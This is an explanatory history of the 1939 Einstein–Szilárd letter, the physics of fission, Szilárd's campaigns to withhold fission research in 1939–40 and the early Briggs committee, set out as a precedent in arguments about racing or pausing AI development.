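# The Einstein–Szilárd letter and the nuclear arms race as precedents in arguments about racing or pausing AI

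## Fission, the bomb and the argument from precedent

On 2 August 1939 the physicist Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had drafted with fellow physicist Leo Szilárd. It warned that research on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany seemed to be pursuing this research. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Since 2022 some people have cited this history as a reason to speed up work on artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival may develop it first. Others think the same history supports slowing down, because the feared rival may not be racing at all and the race may itself be the danger.

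Judging either argument requires a little physics, because the physics determined what a bomb would cost and how doubtful it looked at the time. It also requires some idea of when one case is evidence about another.

### How uranium can explode

In December 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. They expected to find elements close to uranium but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was breaking in two. The pieces weighed slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass had turned into energy. Frisch called the process fission.

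A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a useful explosion needs more than 10^20 fissions. A chain reaction can produce that many. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, and if these split more than one other nucleus on average, the number of fissions grows with every round. Szilárd had the idea while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, but he knew of no element that could sustain such a reaction. The discovery of fission five years later provided a candidate.

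If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and each neutron has probability p of splitting another nucleus, then each fission leads to an average of k = ν × p further fissions. After n rounds, a single fission has led to a round of kⁿ fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k is 2, it takes about 67 rounds to go from one fission to 10²⁰.

So the prospects of a bomb depended first on ν. If each fission released only one neutron on average, no arrangement of uranium could work, because some neutrons are always lost: uranium absorbs some without splitting, impurities absorb others, and the rest escape through the surface. With ν at 2, a chain reaction can lose just under half its neutrons and still keep going; with ν at 2.5, it can lose just under three-fifths. In March 1939 physicists in Paris and at Columbia University in New York found that fission does release neutrons.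 The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the Columbia group put ν at about 2, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The true value is about 2.5.

A favourable ν was still not enough, because more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which only fast neutrons can split. Only 0.7 per cent is the slightly lighter isotope uranium-235, which slow neutrons split readily. The Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* explains that neutrons usually bounce off uranium-238 and slow to an energy at which it absorbs them.

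A moderator avoids this problem. It is a material whose light nuclei slow neutrons without absorbing many of them, so that enough remain to reach the rare uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, but graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) both work if they are pure. On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago under Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee physicist, used graphite and natural uranium to run the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

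That apparatus was a reactor, not a bomb. In a bomb, the material heats up and blows itself apart, which stops the reaction. A reaction that relies on slow neutrons takes too long, so the material blows apart before much of it has fissioned. An explosion needs fast neutrons and a nearly pure material that wastes few of them. It also needs a critical mass, which is enough of that material to keep too many neutrons from escaping through the surface.

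Two materials can fuel a fission bomb. One is uranium-235, which is hard to obtain because it is chemically identical to uranium-238 and differs in mass by little more than one per cent. Engineers therefore had to separate the isotopes physically, in enormous plants. Once they had the metal, they could use a simple design in which a gun barrel fired one piece of uranium into another.

The other material is plutonium, which chemists at Berkeley first isolated in early 1941. Uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside a reactor by absorbing a neutron and then decaying in two steps. Because plutonium is a different element, ordinary chemistry can extract it, which is far cheaper than sorting isotopes. Building the weapon is the hard part, because reactor plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction early. A gun is therefore too slow, and the designers had to crush a ball of plutonium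 with precisely shaped explosives. The United States pursued both routes at once. By Ord's account, the uranium route cost about three times as much and yielded fewer bombs.

None of this was clear in advance. In 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass of uranium. In February 1940 Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a pound or two of pure uranium-235 might be enough with fast neutrons. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than its design needed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, released in August 1945, lists the questions still open in the summer of 1940, starting with whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances. Even in April 1943, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, from a technical history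 of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, nobody had measured how many neutrons a fast fission releases, and it remained possible, though very unlikely, that an efficient explosion could not happen.

The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Only a government could afford that, and only one with a pressing reason would risk that much on physics nobody had confirmed. The motive therefore matters a great deal to everyone who uses the case as a precedent.

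### From Berlin to the Soviet test

Most of these dates follow the chronology that Gosling (2010) compiled for the US Department of Energy in *The Manhattan Project*. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the American bombs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| March 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that fission releases neutrons |
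| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| July 1941 | A British scientific committee, codenamed MAUD, reports that a uranium-235 bomb is feasible |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves the effort to build a bomb |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
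| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 June 1946 | The United States presents its plan for international control of atomic energy |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

### What a precedent can prove

An argument from precedent is a kind of argument from analogy. It uses a case whose outcome is known, the source, to draw a conclusion about a case whose outcome is unknown, the target. Here the source is the bomb and the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or a similar one. The premises can at most make the conclusion plausible.

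Aristotle illustrated the argument from example with two wars. Thebes had fought its neighbours the Phocians and come to grief, so Athens would be wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes. The argument relies on the general claim that it is an evil to make war on neighbours, and the only support for that claim is a single Theban war. Arguments from the bomb have the same structure. The general claim may be that one should build a decisive weapon before a dangerous rival does, or that fear of rivals leads people to race against rivals who aren't racing, but in both cases most of the support comes from one episode.

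Only relevant resemblances strengthen such an argument. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but this gives no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. Similarly, a likeness between two projects in their budgets or the fame of their scientists adds nothing if those things did not affect how the first project turned out. Differences can also be irrelevant. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as sameness in a system of relations, whether or not the things related look alike. The difference between software and uranium is therefore no objection by itself, but a difference in how the rivals stood to one another, or in what each could know, would be.

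The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this into a test in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally related to the inferred feature, and the cases must not differ in any way essential to that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the causal condition is too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred a thirteenth, that metal points would attract lightning. He knew of no cause linking the thirteenth property to the others, but his inference was correct because the properties regularly occurred together.

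That option is mostly unavailable to anyone arguing from the Manhattan Project, because establishing a regularity takes many cases and there was only one Manhattan Project. Nor can anyone test the argument by experiment, as Franklin could propose to do, because the events of 1939 can't be repeated. Ord thinks the problem is partly eased because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which he likens to a natural experiment. Comparing the five attempts helps show which technical obstacles were hard. It helps less with the question of racing, since the attempts took place in the same war and drew on the same published discoveries. Hesse's requirement therefore still applies to that question, and the conclusion carries over only if the shared features are the ones that produced the outcome.

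Both arguments about AI also rest on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if one event had been different. One is that American haste kept Hitler from having the only bomb in the world. Another is that without the fear of Hitler there would have been no bomb in 1945. Such claims need evidence of their own before anyone applies them to a new case.

Even a sound precedent may support only a modest conclusion. One well-documented case shows that something can happen and deserves attention when similar conditions return, but it provides very little evidence of how often it happens. Ord, who had AI in mind among other technologies, claims no more than this. He treats the bomb as a similar case that offers useful warnings but can't reliably predict how events will unfold with another technology.

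### Two readings of one history

A race here means that two or more parties are each trying to get a technology first, and each speeds up because of the others. A mistaken race is a crash effort made in response to a rival effort that does not exist or is far smaller than people believe. The dispute over the bomb is largely about which of these the United States was in from 1939 to 1945.

Defenders of the American decision start from the evidence available to the people who made it. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in the capital of Nazi Germany. In April 1939 German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and the war office began a secret project immediately afterwards. From the spring of 1940 Germany devoted much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin to uranium research. Gosling writes that Roosevelt backed uranium work because he believed the United States could not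 risk Hitler alone possessing such bombs. A defender needs to show only that Washington could not rule out that Germany was close to a bomb, and that one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Failing to build a bomb might lose the war if Germany turned out to be ahead, while building one would waste only some money if Germany turned out to be far behind, since the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the American war effort.

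Critics start from the outcome. In Gosling's judgement, Germany was little nearer to an atomic weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, though Allied fears lasted until an American intelligence mission reached the German scientists' papers in 1944. Yet the Physics History Network holds that fission research got its money, staff and institutional backing only because people feared a Nazi bomb. Together, these findings imply that fear of a rival effort that was nowhere near success led to the real weapon. That fear may also have hastened the next bomb, since Hiroshima proved to every other government that one would work. Critics claim that without this fear the bomb would have come later, and perhaps in peacetime. They cannot easily claim that nobody would ever have built it, because fission had been public knowledge since January 1939.

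The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since a decision can be reasonable on the evidence available and still have terrible results. Gosling's introduction contains material for both readings within two pages. They directly disagree, however, about how good the evidence had to be. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and Britain seem to have spied very little on the German programme, even though fear of Germany was a key motive for them. If they could have found out and did not try, the defence that they could not have known is weaker.

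Four questions therefore apply to each of the cases that follow. The first is whether the rival was really racing. If it was not, the case is a precedent for error. The second is whether fear of the rival changed what people built, and when. Fear cannot have brought the weapon forward if it left the schedule unchanged. The third is whether the participants could have known better at the time. If they could have, their mistake was a failure to look, which others can resolve to avoid, rather than bad luck. The fourth is whether the rival would have matched restraint. Showing that a race was needless does not show that stopping was safe, because the side that stops is exposed to whatever the other side does next.

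## The attempt to withhold fission research, 1939–1940

Early in 1939, before any government had a uranium programme, a few refugee physicists in America tried to keep fission results from reaching Germany. They proposed a publication moratorium, under which scientists would continue their research but withhold the results. The attempt failed in April, when physicists at a Paris laboratory refused to join, but a second attempt in 1940 largely worked. Szilárd pushed for both, and had been thinking about secrecy since before anyone knew of fission.

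### A secret patent

Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, while he was a refugee in England. A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown, which could keep them secret. He warned the authorities that his idea might lead to explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. According to the research group AI Impacts, they had accepted it as a secret patent by 1936.

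What Szilárd hoped to gain from a patent is unclear. Weart thinks he wanted some control over how others used his work, and a patent was the only means a scientist then had. The historian Alex Wellerstein gave a different explanation, reported by the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). Wellerstein thought Szilárd never expected a patent to stop the Germans and was trying to put the idea in front of British officials who might pay for the research.

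Grace later studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, a 2015 summary of her findings, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. It was partly understandable that officials weren't interested, because the patent relied on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Szilárd himself gave up on the patent and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw it. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission that same month, and five weeks after his letter he had to send a telegram to reinstate the patent.

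Szilárd's other idea, which lasted better, was that nuclear physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He proposed this in 1935 to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected that he took out patents to make money. They also thought secrecy was bad for science because it prevented other scientists from criticising the work.

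### "Nuts!"

When Szilárd heard about fission in January 1939, he saw at once that a splitting nucleus might release neutrons. He wanted to reach the two people most likely to have the same thought, Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, but a cold kept him in bed for more than a week.

Others at Columbia had thought of secrecy too. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the laboratory notebook of the physicist John Dunning, whose group had just confirmed fission. On 27 January he wrote that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy could mean internationally. But Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and it was in the newspapers by the 28th.

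Szilárd described what happened next in taped recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. He asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilárd and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

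Szilárd thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that to Fermi this meant playing down something that would probably not happen, while to Szilárd it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. They could have agreed on the ten per cent chance and still disagreed about what to do, because Fermi was judging whether the claim was likely to be true and Szilárd was judging the harm that could follow from ignoring it if it was.

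### Paris and Columbia

On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and this could lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that perhaps physicists should publish nothing about it. But he said that nobody had decided anything yet, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps.

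Szilárd's letter to Joliot did not stop the Paris group from publishing. Two days after Szilárd wrote, Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on uranium fission and assumed every other nuclear laboratory was too. He didn't mention secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if Paris waited. Szilárd sent no cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that they assumed the idea of withholding results had been abandoned, and published. Their note in *Nature* on 18 March reported that fission releases neutrons.

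Meanwhile, Szilárd had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn used it to detect the neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia. Fermi's group found them in a separate experiment. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia.

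A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and urged him to keep the results secret. Fermi thought this was wrong but said he would accept the view of the majority, and he arranged for the journal to hold the papers. When they then heard about the French note, Fermi concluded that they no longer had a secret to keep.

Szilárd disagreed, because the French had reported that fission released neutrons but not how many, and a chain reaction depends on the number. He also thought the Americans had some leverage. If they kept withholding their papers while reading Joliot's, he would eventually have to join them. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

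### The telegram and the French refusal

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban's, sent Halban a telegram he had drafted with Szilárd, asking whether Joliot would delay publication as the Americans were doing. Under the proposed arrangement, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date established who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

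This plan was more practical than Szilárd's 1935 proposal because members would keep credit for their discoveries and still know what the others were doing. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, was also part of the plan. Bohr doubted that important results could be kept from military experts, but he went along and drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen.

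The French remained. From interviews and later recollections, Weart pieced together why they refused:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The team did not believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement, and if others published, the French would lose credit for their work. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them.
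- They wanted to develop nuclear power and might have had trouble raising the money if someone else was first to publish.
- Even if everyone kept the agreement, they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Scientists in both countries surely knew already that chain reactions mattered.
- They thought that the news was out. An American news agency, Science Service, had reported on 24 February that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium, and in March it wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of that work.

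Many physicists acted on the belief that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind, one made from several tons of natural uranium.

The Carnegie result was harmless because those neutrons came out seconds after fission, from the radioactive fragments, and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But the French did not know this when they replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilárd cabled back that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate and asked again whether they would wait. On 7 April the French answered that Joliot thought they should publish now. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives only one reason for the refusal, a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

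Pegram then decided that the Columbia papers should be published too. By Szilárd's account, Pegram did so partly because Rabi mistakenly believed the results had leaked. Rabi had visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about them, but Szilárd had told Goldhaber himself, after asking him to keep them secret.

### What the second paper set off

On the day they refused, the French sent *Nature* an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. The paper appeared on 22 April and put the number at about 3.5, well above both the Columbia estimate and the true value. At 3.5, a chain reaction could lose about 70 per cent of its neutrons and still continue, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier to sustain than it is.

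The paper drew a quick reaction. On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of an explosive. In Göttingen the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which arranged the secret meeting of 29 April. Officials there decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and the chairman banned the export of uranium compounds. Badash and colleagues describe a similar rush in London, where the physicist George Thomson alerted his government. By 26 April a minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain whatever uranium they could from Belgium. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, but Weart is less sure of that.

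MIRI concludes that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. This seems too strong. Only small-scale research began in April 1939, and the British had nearly dropped theirs by the time Frisch and Peierls calculated, a year later, how little uranium-235 a bomb might need.

It's also hard to say how long silence would have lasted. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and the Berkeley physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, so the idea was bound to spread. The measurement was harder to repeat because it needed a strong radioactive source and someone who thought the question mattered. Only the groups in Paris and New York were working on it. If both had kept quiet, German physicists might have lacked the measurement for some months, but probably not for years. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in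 Berlin, published an article on the uses of nuclear energy in which he calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

### The second attempt

The war led scientists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission after September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilárd asked the US government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy, and even suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral told the scientists that they could censor themselves if they liked, but that the government would do nothing.

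So Szilárd tried to get research withheld one author at a time. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it. He then used the paper as a threat, through a letter from Einstein that reached the White House in March and said the paper would be published unless somebody held it back. Szilárd also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

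Fermi and Anderson next measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which would determine whether graphite could serve as a moderator. They found that it absorbs very few. When Szilárd suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram now took Szilárd's side and Fermi gave way.

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. The paper predicted that a reactor would make a new element capable of fission, now known as plutonium. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest way to get material for a bomb. Szilárd wrote back, hinting at an official policy of secrecy that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay the paper.

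One important paper was still published. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen how their work related to fission, but other physicists had, and protests against its publication came from as far away as Britain.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had talked to Szilárd at length about secrecy, had found a better method. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he argued for censorship on one of its committees. The Smyth Report dates this to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His subcommittee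 cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. The sensitive papers would eventually be printed with their original dates and a note praising their authors' public spirit.

The editors agreed, and within a few weeks sensitive American work on fission stopped appearing in print. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was essentially at war. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

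### Did it hold Germany back?

Withholding Turner's plutonium paper probably made little difference to Germany. By Ord's account, German scientists had the same idea in July 1940, two months after he did. The best argument for secrecy concerns graphite.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from the German firm Siemens. They wanted the absorption cross-section of carbon, which expresses how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron as if the nucleus were a target of a certain area. Physicists measure it in barns, and a millibarn is a thousandth of a barn. Bothe put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. He then used the formula

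σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is the absorption cross-section, N the number of atoms per unit of volume, σₛ the cross-section for scattering (a neutron bouncing off a nucleus), and L the average distance he had measured, 36 centimetres.

Walther Bothe measured a neutron absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. He burned a sample to find out how much of that came from impurities, and the ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, plus or minus 1. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that even the purest graphite industry could make was hardly usable. German scientists turned to heavy water but never had enough of it.

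The true figure for carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) traces Bothe's error to two causes. The first was his value for σₛ, which was 4 barns; the modern value is 4.93. Because σₛ is in the denominator, this made his answer too high. With the right value, his data give about 7.7 millibarns for the graphite. Boron in the graphite caused most of the remaining difference. There were only about seven boron atoms per million, but a boron nucleus is some 240,000 times as likely as a carbon nucleus to capture a slow neutron. Much of the boron escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the sample, so he attributed its neutron absorption to the carbon.

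In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's absorption cross-section at 3.0 millibarns. Weart argues that publishing this figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Bothe would have seen that his own figure was more than twice theirs and might have looked for an impurity. The British case suggests that sharing the result could have corrected his error. British researchers made a similar mistake about graphite, and Ord reports that the Americans later told them about it, but nobody told the Germans.

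There are good reasons to doubt the story, though. Soviet physicists also found that graphite was a good moderator and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. According to Ord, the countries that could have used the information don't seem to have noticed. German scientists also found part of the error without American help. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but rejected carbon anyway because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

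Park and colleagues think the army was right. The Siemens graphite contained more boron than any of the American graphites Fermi considered. The best raw material was petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, but Germany's imports from America had stopped in January 1940. All kinds of coke were scarce because the steel industry needed them. Heating the graphite did not remove the boron, and the chemical process that does dates from 1947.

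The American work also suggests that a German physicist who had read Fermi's favourable 1940 figure for carbon would still have needed very pure graphite. The figure did not give Fermi a reactor, and Park and colleagues think he got it through errors in his method. In January 1941 he burned a graphite sample and was as puzzled as Bothe by the missing boron. His team did not reach a k of 0.995, just short of a chain reaction, until May 1942, when it used graphite made from an unusually pure Pennsylvania coke.

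So secrecy probably helped to leave a German error uncorrected, but Germany may have been unable to build what the error ruled out. MIRI similarly judges that Szilárd's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

### What the silence gave away

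The censorship also gave the Soviet Union reason to suspect the work it was meant to hide. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Breit probably could not have prevented this, since a censor can hold back a paper but can't easily supply a convincing replacement. The inference did not lead directly to a Soviet bomb. The German invasion in 1941 made uranium a lower priority for the Soviet Union, and its programme was still small in 1943.

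Censorship could also keep useful results from friendly countries. The British continued to regard carbon as an unlikely moderator, a mistake they could have corrected sooner if they had seen the American measurement.

Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists expected the secrecy around fission research to be temporary. Instead, their system of reviewing papers passed to a civilian government agency and then to the army, and it helped create the lasting secrecy around nuclear weapons. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd's campaign for secrecy had more influence in the long run than either his patent or the letter to Roosevelt.

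### Why 1940 was different

The war was one reason only the second scheme worked. In 1939 Szilárd was asking scientists in countries at peace to give up a custom they valued because of a weapon most of them thought would never exist. By June 1940 France was falling, and Lawrence and others had changed their minds. Both schemes protected authors' claims to their discoveries, so that protection can't explain the difference.

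People also came to take the bomb more seriously. In June 1939, Peierls had some doubts about publishing a paper on critical mass, but went ahead because a bomb seemed so unlikely. The following spring, he and Frisch sent a much lower estimate of the critical mass to the British government in a secret memorandum instead of publishing it. Britain was at war by then, so the lower estimate may not have been the only reason for secrecy.

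The 1940 scheme also needed fewer people to agree. In 1939 one laboratory was enough to break the agreement, and it was a serious competitor that had already published part of what the others wanted to withhold. By 1940 the war had stopped the British and French from publishing, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal. Breit could also write to editors as a member of the National Academy, while Szilárd had no job or official standing.

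Neither attempt tested whether a rival would match restraint, because Germany was never asked to join. The physicists were trying to keep a lead over Germany, and none of them proposed to stop work. Szilárd wanted it to go faster, and in July 1939 he was urging Fermi to skip the detailed measurements and gather enough graphite and uranium to try for a chain reaction. Szilárd recalled that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. The work stopped because the government had not yet paid for the graphite and Fermi had gone off to study cosmic rays, not out of caution.

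## The Einstein–Szilárd letter and how much it caused

In the summer of 1939 Szilárd was short of money for graphite and worried that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, the best source of ore. He wanted someone to warn the Belgians. Einstein knew the Belgian royal family, and Szilárd knew Einstein well from designing a refrigerator with him in the 1920s. On 12 July Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to Long Island, where Einstein was staying. Einstein told them he hadn't even thought of a chain reaction in uranium, but he quickly saw what it could mean and dictated a letter to the Belgian ambassador.

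The letter to Roosevelt grew out of this smaller plan. A friend sent Szilárd to Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, and Sachs offered to deliver a letter if someone more prominent would sign it. Teller drove Szilárd back to Long Island, where Einstein dictated a version in German. Szilárd then dictated the English text to a stenographer at Columbia, so most of the wording is his, though Einstein went over it with him and took responsibility for it.

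### What Einstein asked for

*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reproduces the two-page letter in full. Einstein told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He called a bomb "conceivable" but much less certain. He imagined a boat carrying it into a port, because the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft.

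He then suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to stay in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, above all on securing a supply of uranium ore. He would also help speed up the experiments, which were straining university budgets, by raising money from private donors if needed and perhaps by persuading industrial laboratories to lend equipment. Einstein did not ask for a weapons programme or for government funding of the research.

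The letter mentions Germany only in its last paragraph. Einstein wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this may have been because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to an institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American work. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. His information about uranium sales fits the export ban that German officials had agreed on in April, but a ban showed only that they thought uranium might be valuable, whether for a bomb, a source of power or research.

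Popular accounts overstate what the letter asked for. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, the two men urge the United States to begin its own weapons research immediately. *Time* describes the Manhattan Project as "born" with Einstein's signature. The AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, lists the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project. This mistake matters when people use the letter as a precedent. Einstein recommended that the government follow the research, help it along and secure raw materials, none of which requires a crash programme.

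### The Briggs committee

The outbreak of war delayed Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt until 11 October. According to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011), Roosevelt learned what was in the letter and told his military adviser, "This requires action." Sachs later told a longer story, the details of which depend on his memory. In it, Roosevelt was unconvinced until breakfast the next day, when Sachs described how Napoleon had turned away an inventor who offered him steamships. Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to see that the Nazis "don't blow us up".

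Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, and its other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. It first met on 21 October, with Szilárd, Wigner and Teller present. The Army officer doubted that a bomb was possible but agreed to $6,000 for materials. The sum was small but still an advance, since scientists had already approached the Army and Navy and got nothing, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

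Five days after the meeting, Szilárd sent Briggs a memorandum titled *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939). He wanted to pile up about 100 tons of graphite, with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it, and see whether a chain reaction started. The materials were worth at most about $150,000, and he hoped that companies would lend them, since most would be undamaged by the experiment. He advised spending nothing on the large experiment until he and Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, because the experiment was bound to fail if carbon absorbed a lot of them.

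He also thought that a failed experiment would be useful, because it would show that nobody could produce a chain reaction by simple means in the near future. Without that knowledge, he wrote, uranium experiments in "certain other countries" would remain a constant potential threat.

Progress was slow. On 1 November the committee named a bomb as one possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates the first transfer of money, the $6,000, to February 1940 and the committee's next meeting to 28 April. Einstein wrote again in March, reporting that German uranium research had become secret and had spread to a second institute, which the government had taken over. In April he wrote to call for work on a larger scale and to back a plan for a nonprofit organisation to raise the money. This was much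 more than he had asked for in August, but far less than the programme that followed.

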